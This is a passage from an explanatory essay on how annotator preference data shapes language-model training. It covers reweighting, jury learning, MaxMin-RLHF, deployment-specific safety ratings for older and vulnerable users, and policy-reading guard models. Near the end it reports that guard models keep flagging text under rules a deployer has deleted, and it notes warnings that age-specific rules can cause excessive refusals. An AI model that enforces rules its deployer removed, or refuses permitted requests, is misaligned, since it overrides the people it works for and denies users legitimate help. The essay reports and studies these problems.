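On ordinary Chatbot Arena comparisons, the benefit depended on where the context came from. When GPT-4 inferred it from the prompt and the answers, the trained model's accuracy rose only from 77.2 to 78.1 percent. When GPT-4 also saw which answer the person had chosen, accuracy reached 90.9 percent, but a context written with that knowledge can reveal the choice. Asking users or annotators for the context would probably work better than guessing it.

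A model that receives no context about the user still makes choices that fit some users better than others. In one experiment, GPT-4 labeled the test examples as each of five invented users would, based on their profiles. With no profile, the trained model agreed with one user 78 percent of the time and with another only 31 percent. Giving it a profile inferred from 32 of a user's choices raised average agreement across all five from 53 to 76 percent, close to the 80 percent it achieved with the original profiles.

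Annotators need more time when they have to read a context, and whoever writes the contexts decides which kinds of users the training data covers. If the contexts describe only pharmacists and healthy adults, no annotator will judge what to tell a frail patient.

### Training annotators to fit the formula

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, try to make annotators' choices fit the formula the algorithm assumes. Participants compared short paths of a vehicle on a grid. The vehicle lost one point for each move, gained one for a coin, and gained 50 for reaching the goal.

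The usual assumption is that people prefer the path with the higher partial return, which is the number of points collected along it. Another is that they prefer the path with less regret, meaning fewer points lost compared with the best possible play. Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from the goal. Path A goes three moves in the wrong direction and picks up two coins, for −1 point. Path B goes three moves towards the goal, for −3. A has the higher partial return, but B has less regret because the vehicle can still finish with 45 points in total after B, compared with at most 41 after A.

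The results were mixed:

| What the researchers did | People per condition | Did choices move significantly towards the intended formula? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Displayed each path's partial return or regret | 39–43 | Yes, for both |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Yes, for both |
| Taught it in one game, then tested another | 10 | Only for partial return |
| Changed the wording of the question | 9 | Only for partial return |

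The first method isn't practical because it requires already knowing people's values. The researchers suspect that calculating regret was too tiring in the third. Rewording the question takes the least effort. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices towards partial return. But when the researchers added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, a question meant to encourage one formula significantly moved people towards another.

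With a closer fit, the algorithm usually learned the game's values better. The competing formulas largely coincide for a single chatbot answer, so this approach matters more for AI agents that take many steps.

The researchers want to change how people express their values without changing the values themselves. They could check this in the game because they had set the values. Outside the game, a developer who asked annotators which medical answer has the better immediate outcome might get tidier data that leaves out the next day's side effects. Nobody could then tell from the choices that annotators cared about those side effects.

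### Giving suspect choices less weight

A developer who already has the data can still change how the reward model learns from it. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving less influence to choices that reflect errors like the one in Tversky and Kahneman's Linda experiment. The experiment described Linda as a bright philosophy graduate who had cared about discrimination as a student. Most people thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

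They start from the Bradley-Terry formula with an extra term, the rationality parameter λ:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(r(A) − r(B))))

At λ = 0, choices are coin flips, and the higher λ is, the more closely they follow the scores. Developers normally use one value for every choice. Horter and colleagues calculate a separate one for each:

λ = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

Here D is an AI judge's estimate of the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the choice, θ is a threshold, and k sets how sharply λ falls as D passes θ. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice with D = 0.2 gets a λ of 0.95, and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05.

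Suppose three of four annotators give the wrong answer about Linda, and the judge rates their choices at 0.8 and the fourth annotator's at 0.2. With λ fixed at 1, the reward model learns a gap of 1.1 in favour of the wrong answer. With separate values of λ, the best fit is a gap of about 2.6 in favour of the right answer, even though only one annotator chose it.

The correction works because λ depends on which answer the annotator chose. If the judge instead gave all four choices a λ of 0.5 because the question was confusing, the best-fitting gap in favour of the wrong answer would double to 2.2. At a lower λ, the same three-to-one vote implies a stronger preference.

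The researchers tested the method on questions designed to expose 29 cognitive biases. They simulated annotators' labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. The starting model gave the right answer 42 percent of the time. Ordinary training on these labels reduced that to under 2 percent, while training with varying λ raised it to 68 percent.

The gains depended on how well the judge recognised each bias. The method beat ordinary training by over 80 points on the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85 percent of the time, but by at most 1 point on the four where its accuracy was below 55 percent. The researchers also needed 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge where it was consistently wrong.

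### When down-weighting silences a minority

All of Horter and colleagues' test questions had a reference answer, which most preference data lacks. Without reference answers, a method that treats disagreement as evidence of unreliability can down-weight annotators for holding a minority view.

Suppose 73 of 100 annotators would tell the employee to confront her colleague, and the developer weights each annotator by the share of the group who agree with them. The 73 get a weight of 0.73 each and the other 27 get 0.27. The weighted vote is then 88% to 12%, and the score gap doubles from 1 to 2. The minority loses more than half its influence, even though its members made no mistake.

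Horter and colleagues' judge assesses a choice by its content, not its popularity, so a dissenter can gain influence, as the Linda example shows. But it might misclassify a value as a bias. The paper's examples of human irrationality include greater sensitivity to losses than to equal gains. An annotator who rejects the painkiller answer because they count harm five times over fits that description. Discounting their choice would raise the risk threshold, and the developer might record the change as correcting an error.

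The researchers acknowledge the risk of paternalism but say they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This defense is convincing for probability errors like the one about Linda, but not for caution, which can be either an error or a considered view.

A developer can look for the problem by comparing each group's share of annotators with its share of the total weight. If a group makes up 20 of 100 annotators, and its choices have an average weight of 0.4 while everybody else's have 0.8, it holds only about 11 percent of the weight. The weights could still be right, because the group might contain more careless people. Questions with obvious answers would help to distinguish carelessness from unusual values.

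### Choosing a jury

Jury learning requires the developer to say whose labels should decide. Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, used 107,620 social media comments, each with toxicity ratings from five people, to train a model that predicts how any of the 17,280 annotators would rate a new comment. The developer specifies a jury of twelve, such as six men and six women. The software draws 100 juries that match, averages the predicted ratings in each, and takes the median:

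verdict = median over juries of (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₂) / 12

Ratings run from 0 to 4, and a comment counts as toxic if the jury's verdict is 1 or more. Suppose women would rate a comment 1.3 and men 0.8. A 12-person jury with three women gives it 0.93, and raising the number of women to six brings the verdict to 1.05, which makes the comment toxic. The software can also find the smallest change in the jury that reverses a verdict, which here is going from three women to five.

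Jury learning's predictions missed an individual's rating by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that does not account for who is rating. For Black annotators, the standard model's error was 1.12 points, and jury learning reduced it to 0.65. A version given annotators' groups but not their individual histories had an error of 0.81, which fits the earlier evidence that demographics reveal only a little about one person.

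The researchers asked online moderators to compose a jury for an imaginary platform. The 16 juries they could analyse had 2.9 times as many non-White members as juries matching the original data would have. Their verdicts differed from a standard classifier's on 13.6 percent of comments, which tended to be the ones annotators disagreed about most. Some of these differences may come from the jury model's greater accuracy rather than the different jurors, because the comparison changed both at once.

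Jury learning needs enough annotators from each group, as well as personal details about them that create the privacy risks described earlier. The jurors never see the new comment or talk to each other, so the verdict is a prediction of what they would say. Whoever picks the jury also introduces their own bias. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that racist jurors would produce a racist model, and that a company could use a jury to avoid blame. They recommend publishing the jury's composition.

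If each community can have its own model, nobody has to choose one community's preferences over another's. *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) predicted which comments would win more votes in 45 Reddit communities by learning how much each community cares about 19 qualities, including humour, politeness and tradition. For example, a history forum rewarded long comments, while a forum about malicious compliance rewarded sarcasm.

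### Protecting the worst-served group

If everyone has to use the same model, a developer can try to protect whichever group it serves worst. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, start from the way an ordinary reward model pools groups:

p = η₁p₁ + η₂p₂ + …

Each p on the right is the share of a group that prefers answer A, and η is the group's share of the data. If one group supplies 90 percent of the data and 30 percent of that group prefer A, while 95 percent of the other group do, the pooled share is 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.95, or 36.5 percent, so the reward model learns that B is better.

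When one reward model serves everybody, there is a proven minimum for how much a group loses. This minimum rises as the group's share of the data shrinks and as its preferences become more distinctive. In a demonstration with film reviews, the majority cared about positive sentiment and the minority about brevity. The trained model wrote very positive text and ignored length.

Their alternative sorts the comparisons into groups with similar preferences and fits a reward model to each. It then trains the language model to make the lowest group reward, min(V₁, V₂, …), as high as possible, where V is the average reward for one group. Suppose a developer has three possible models:

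| Model | Reward for 90% of users | Reward for 10% of users | Average | Lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 10 | 1 | 9.1 | 1 |
| Y | 8 | 6 | 7.8 | 6 |
| Z | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.1 |

Maximising the average reward selects X, which serves the minority badly. Maximising the lowest reward selects Z, although moving from Y to Z lowers the reward by 1.9 points for nine in ten users and raises it by only 0.1 for the rest. Many people would choose Y, which neither rule selects.

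The rule also assumes that a score of 6 means the same for every group, but only the differences between scores matter in a Bradley-Terry model. The minority's reward model would fit the data equally well if every score were 10 higher. The lowest rewards would then be 10 for X, 8 for Y and 6.1 for Z, and the rule would select X, the majority's favourite. A developer could instead measure each group's improvement over the starting model, but that is also a choice about what counts as being badly served.

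Because the method infers its groups from the data, the worst-served group could consist of careless annotators, or of people who want help with toxic requests, as many LMArena visitors seemed to. A developer would need to check who is in that group before letting it determine how the model behaves.

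## Fitting the bias to the place where the model will be used

Someone still has to decide whose judgment counts, whether a developer selects a jury or protects the worst-served group. One proposal is to decide this separately for each use. A tool for pharmacists and a homework helper for children would have different annotators, questions and limits on risk.

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) notes that the OECD's classification of AI systems, the US NIST framework and the EU's AI Act already recognise that risk depends on the people a system affects, but that practical tools for applying this idea to general-purpose language models are largely missing.

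### Comparing the use with the data

The deployer, the company or institution that offers the model to users, first writes down who will use the model, who else its answers will affect, what can go wrong, and how much risk is acceptable. It then compares these requirements with the record of how the preference data was produced. Where the data doesn't meet them, the deployer can have the developer recruit other annotators, reweight the existing votes, or rewrite the annotation policy.

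For example, a British home-care company might want an assistant that answers clients' questions about medicines. A developer might offer it a model trained on the specimen dataset described earlier, in which 240 UK adults compared answers about common medicines.

| | What the use requires | What the record shows | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users | Clients mostly over 75, many taking several medicines | Adults of all ages, matched to the population | Recruit more people over 75 |
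| Others affected | Relatives and care workers who hand out the tablets | No separate sample of carers | Recruit carers and report their votes separately |
| Question | Which answer is better for a client with several prescriptions? | "Which answer would you rather receive if you had asked this?" | Collect new judgments |
| Stakes and acceptable risk | A bleed or fall could put a client in hospital, so the company accepts less risk | Pharmacists estimated the chance of harm for adults in general | Get a new estimate and rewrite the policy |
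| Candidate responses | Some answers should ask what else the client takes | Answers varied in caution | Check for such answers, and generate them if there are none |

The company should write the second column before it sees the third. Otherwise it can describe its users in whatever way makes the existing annotators look suitable.

### Reweighting the votes

Reweighting is the cheapest repair because it needs no new judgments. Say that 80 of 100 annotators are American and 20 are Indian, and that 70 percent of the Americans and 40 percent of the Indians approve an answer. Overall, 64 percent approve. But the product's users will be 30 percent American and 70 percent Indian, so the developer gives each annotator a weight:

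weight = group's share of users / group's share of annotators

| | Annotators | Approve | Share of users | Weight | Weighted approvals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American | 80 | 56 | 30% | 0.375 | 21 |
| Indian | 20 | 8 | 70% | 3.5 | 28 |
| Total | 100 | 64 | 100% | | 49 |

Approval falls from 64 to 49 percent. If approving meant choosing this answer over one alternative, the score gap would fall from 0.58 to −0.04. If the model initially gave each answer half the time, training with β = 0.1 would make it give this answer 40 percent of the time instead of 99.7 percent.

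The weights make the estimate less precise, because most of the result now depends on 20 people. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 100² / (80 × 0.375² + 20 × 3.5²) ≈ 39

The margin of error grows from about 9 percentage points to about 16, so the developer can't tell whether most users would approve. If one Indian annotator changes their mind, the result moves by 3.5 points. Recruiting another 50 Indian annotators would raise the effective sample size to about 123, a large improvement for a 50% increase in annotators.

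Even a precise 49 percent would be an awkward basis for one product. If everybody gets the same answer, at most 51 percent of users get the one they prefer. Giving Americans this answer and Indians the alternative raises that share to 63 percent. The other 37 percent still get the answer they don't prefer, because people within each country disagree.

Weighting cannot represent a group missing from the data. If all 20 Indian annotators are young English speakers in large cities, a weight of 3.5 gives them more influence but still leaves out the preferences of a farmer who speaks only Hindi.

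Weighting also can't correct ratings collected with a bad question. If annotators had no preference but had to give a rating, that rating still doesn't reflect a preference after it is multiplied by 3.5. For routine exchanges such as greetings, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking only whether an answer is acceptable.

Weights also cannot recover a preference for an answer that nobody offered. Zhang and colleagues compare this to asking someone who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit, to choose between an apple and a banana.

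### How much risk a use can bear

In the painkiller example, the 2 percent chance of harm could be an average over everyone who might ask. It might be 1.5 percent for 95 users in 100 and 11.5 percent for the other five, who are frail. An annotator who accepts up to a 4.8 percent chance of harm would approve the dose for all of them. If half of the home-care company's clients are frail, the average chance of harm is 6.5 percent, and the same annotator should choose the referral.

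The threshold can also change with the use, since it depends on how bad the harm is compared with the benefit, and on how much a refusal hurts the user. If a bleed does twice as much damage to a frail person, the threshold falls from 4.8 to 2.4 percent. If a user lives hours from a pharmacy, and a refusal would hurt her as much as relief would help her, it rises from 4.8 to 9.5 percent.

Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *GRANDGUARD*, studied this problem for older users. One example is a request for instructions on repairing a ceiling light alone in the dark, a task that is much more likely to end in a serious fall for someone with limited mobility. They identified 50 types of risk from incident reports, earlier interview studies and 1,000 posts on an elder-care forum. They then gave ten models 500 risky requests and counted an answer as safe only if it mentioned the age-related danger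 and avoided enabling it.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered safely 89.8 percent of the time, GPT-5.1 56.2 percent and GPT-4.1-mini 22.6 percent. Seven of the ten models, all from 2025, failed more than half the time. Many failures were partial. For example, an answer that recommended waiting for help but never mentioned age would fail, though plenty of healthy 70-year-olds would prefer it. The researchers recommend collecting ratings from older adults in future work, so the study hasn't fully matched its annotators to its users.

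Kempermann and colleagues tested whether a single safety rating can serve people in different circumstances. They asked three models for health and financial advice, then had another model rate the answers from 1 to 7, with and without a description of the user written by professionals in the US. Without a description, the answers averaged about 5, which is safe on that scale. The same answers fell to about 3, "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable users and scored between 5 and 6 for the least vulnerable. A developer using the rating without descriptions would therefore be far too lax with highly vulnerable users and slightly too cautious with the least vulnerable.

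Those users were invented, but *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) studied real ones. The researchers paid 1,252 people in India, Brazil, Nigeria and Pakistan to donate their ChatGPT histories, which contained 15,555 conversations about health. A language model scored the answers with the rubric from *Safe for Whom?*, which considers how likely and how severe harm would be, and whether the answer includes adequate safeguards. Between 21 and 26 percent of conversations in each country contained at least one answer scoring 3 or lower, which the researchers call high-risk.

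For 5,657 conversations, the researchers could also build a profile from what the user had revealed earlier. Rescoring with the profile raised the share rated high-risk by 13 to 17 percentage points, such as from 29 to 44 percent in India. About a quarter of the conversations that had seemed low-risk were now rated high-risk. The share rose most for fitness advice, by 26 to 30 points. Fasting or heavy lifting is fine for most people but can be dangerous for someone with an ulcer or a history of surgery.

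These risk scores come from a model and don't measure actual injuries. A judge that has just read a list of illnesses may rate every answer as riskier, and no clinicians rated the answers for comparison. The participants were crowdworkers, not representative samples of their countries. Still, the results with real histories point in the same direction as those Kempermann and colleagues found with invented users.

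Researchers in Germany and Britain designed the rubric, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used its scale and scoring rule unchanged in four countries where many people have much less access to a doctor. They argue that a missing referral does the most harm in such places, because the user has nobody else to catch a mistake. But advice to see a doctor is also less useful to someone who can't reach one. Scarce care makes both wrong answers and refusals more harmful, so it isn't obvious whether the threshold there should be higher or lower. Local clinicians and patients would be better placed to judge than either team.

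### Following the custom or the user

The employee whose colleague takes credit for her work might live in a country where people expect indirect feedback, but prefer plain speaking herself. A product built for that country could follow the custom and suggest that she talk to him privately, or follow her preference and help her confront him.

*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) tests models on conflicts between a social custom and a personal preference. In one, an Indian custom of waiting for the host conflicts with a guest's wish to start while the food is hot. Mistral-7B almost always chose the custom, even when both people in the scenario preferred to ignore it. Llama-3.1-8B often chose the personal preference. Averaged across models, preferences were chosen more often in Western and Latin American settings than in South Asian, East Asian and Middle Eastern ones. Some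 of this gap could reflect real differences in how strict the customs are, but it could also come from stereotypes in the training data.

The researchers then asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the UK and the US what they would do in such situations and what would be socially appropriate. The answers to the two questions differed somewhat. Brazilians and Indians allowed more room for personal preference in their own behaviour than they thought appropriate, while Americans and South Africans allowed less. A developer who asks only one of these questions can't assume that people would answer the other the same way.

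Participants agreed with each other least when the scenario was set in their own country. Treating agreement as a sign of quality can therefore mislead a developer, because outsiders may agree about a custom because they know little about it. Local annotators are more likely to know when people ignore it. A developer building a product for one country needs to know the spread of local opinion as well as the majority view.

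If the user would bear most of the consequences of breaking a custom, it seems best for the product to explain the custom and then help her do what she wants. Custom deserves more weight when the consequences fall on a host or a colleague, since it is some evidence of what they expect. It also deserves more weight in an etiquette guide for business travellers than in a personal assistant. Borah and colleagues caution against using models as arbiters of cultural norms, and their test left out compromises, such as asking the host whether it is all right to start.

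### Safety policies that deployers write

Most deployers can't train their own model, so they need another way to impose their requirements. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models that read a written policy and a piece of text and judge whether the text breaks the policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts this with an ordinary safety classifier, which is not given the policy and has to infer it from thousands of labelled examples. An ordinary classifier has to be retrained when the policy changes, while a deployer using gpt-oss-safeguard only edits the written policy. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes deployers using their own taxonomy, definitions and thresholds. A gaming forum, for instance, could write its own definition of cheating.

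Fan and colleagues wrote such a policy for older users. With it, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model caught 86 percent of risky requests, up from 38 percent under its original setup, and the proportion of false alarms among its flags did not rise. The policy lists the same 50 types of risk that the researchers used to build the test, so the result shows that the model can apply the policy, not that the policy is right. A care home could make the rules stricter about financial decisions, while a family might care more about falls. Fan and colleagues warn that such rules can lead to excessive refusals, reduce older people's autonomy, and treat age as incapacity.

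The models make many mistakes when they apply several policies at once. In OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the larger model judged a text correctly under every policy supplied 46.3 percent of the time, and the smaller one 43.6 percent. This measure is demanding, since a model that was right 92.5 percent of the time on each of ten policies, with independent errors, would get all ten right only 46 percent of the time. Still, a deployer with a long list of requirements should expect the model to misapply some of them.

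OpenAI also reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than a model that reads a written policy, but those labels require the annotators that the policy was supposed to replace. Reading a policy for every message is also slow and expensive. OpenAI uses faster classifiers to pick out the content that needs a closer look, but safety reasoning has still taken up to 16 percent of total computing power in some of its launches. Although the deployer can read the model's reasoning, that reasoning may misstate the policy.

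A guard model can also keep enforcing rules that the deployer has removed. *LPG* (2026) tested this by deleting from a policy only the rule that a text had broken, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, changed its verdict 64 percent of the time, or 82 percent when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, which its developers built for custom policies, did so only 36 percent of the time. If a nursing college deleted a rule against giving doses, a guard like this might still flag them. Newer models score well on ordinary tests, and the 4-billion-parameter version of *AdaGuard* (2026) reaches 89.3 percent accuracy on its developers' own test. But accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model is following the deployer's policy or a different standard that happens to give the same verdicts.

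Local policies may work worst in local languages. OpenAI tested the models' general knowledge in 14 languages, but not how well they apply a policy in them. Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026), in *UbuntuGuard*, did this for ten African languages. The F1 scores below combine how many violations a model catches with how many of its flags are correct:

| Model | All in English | Conversation in an African language, policy in English | Both in an African language |
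| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |

A community that writes its rules in its own language could therefore get weaker protection than one that writes them in English. Some of the drop may come from translation, since the researchers used Google Translate and had native speakers check samples in only four languages. The policies also aren't fully local, because GPT-5 wrote the rules, although health workers, lawyers, religious leaders and other professionals in six African countries wrote the original questions.

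### Objections to letting the use decide

A deployer's "requirements" may just be its commercial interests. A pharmacy chain could choose whatever level of acceptable risk sells the most painkillers, and a companion app could decide that its users need to come back every day. Writing the requirements down makes them easier to criticize, and a company would find it harder to defend "increase sales" as a safety standard. But this works only if outsiders can read the document and people outside the sales department can change it.

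A model may harm people who never use it. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella describe a conversation in which ChatGPT advised a parent against tuberculosis screening for an exposed infant. In their Nigerian data, 11 percent of women's conversations about health concerned a dependent, compared with 1 percent of men's. Weighting annotators to match the users would represent these women proportionally but leave out the children. The procedure can include the children because it lists the people affected separately from the users. But infants can't annotate, so the deployer would have to ask paediatricians how the model's advice is likely to affect them, then decide how much that should count against a parent's preference.

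Local norms may also deny people's rights. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that OpenAI was working on a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates government. This version might restrict some content, and one person who worked on the project said the UAE hoped it would express the monarchy's political line. G42's chairman is the country's national security adviser, and an investment fund that G42 backs bought OpenAI shares in October 2025. The article doesn't show that the investment influenced the project, but in such a case it is hard to separate a country's norms from its government's wishes or the developer's interests.

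OpenAI responds by limiting what a local version can change. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), published the same day, describes a pilot for students in Estonia that uses local curricula. OpenAI rules out helping with persecution or mass surveillance anywhere. In its own consumer products, localization may change language and tone but not the substance or balance of the facts, and ChatGPT must tell users when it has left something out for legal reasons.

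These limits are useful but have gaps. The promise about facts covers products OpenAI offers directly to consumers, so it may not apply to a version for a government's own use. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also makes an exception for legal compliance, so a government can get more from OpenAI by turning a norm into law. Albergotti gives the example of a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where someone asking about gay rights might receive only a notice that the request violates the law. The user would at least know that something was missing. A deployer that wants to protect rights against local norms needs a minimum standard like the one Kazeev and Phan propose, and has to defend that standard on its merits.

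The hardest objection in practice is that a general-purpose model has no single population to match, because the same assistant answers the pharmacist, the parent and the frail client. A developer can set broad limits for everybody and leave the rest to deployers' policies and to what each user discloses. But Kempermann and colleagues found that what users disclose isn't enough. They added as many as five facts about the user to each request, choosing either the facts people said they would mention or those that professionals considered most relevant. Neither choice fully closed the gap between the safety ratings made with and without a full description of the user.

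An assistant that remembers what users have told it could respond more safely. In most of the high-risk conversations that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella examined, the user had already mentioned a risk such as an ulcer, surgery or suicidal thoughts. Using that information for safety means storing and reading people's medical details, so Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest profiles that stay on the user's device, expire, or remain under the user's control.

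The model has no history to consult for a new user. If it gives everyone the painkiller dose, it exposes the five frail users in 100 to an 11.5 percent chance of harm, and if it refuses everyone, it fails the other 95. It could instead ask whether the user has an ulcer or kidney trouble and what other medicines she takes, and most people would only have to send one extra message.
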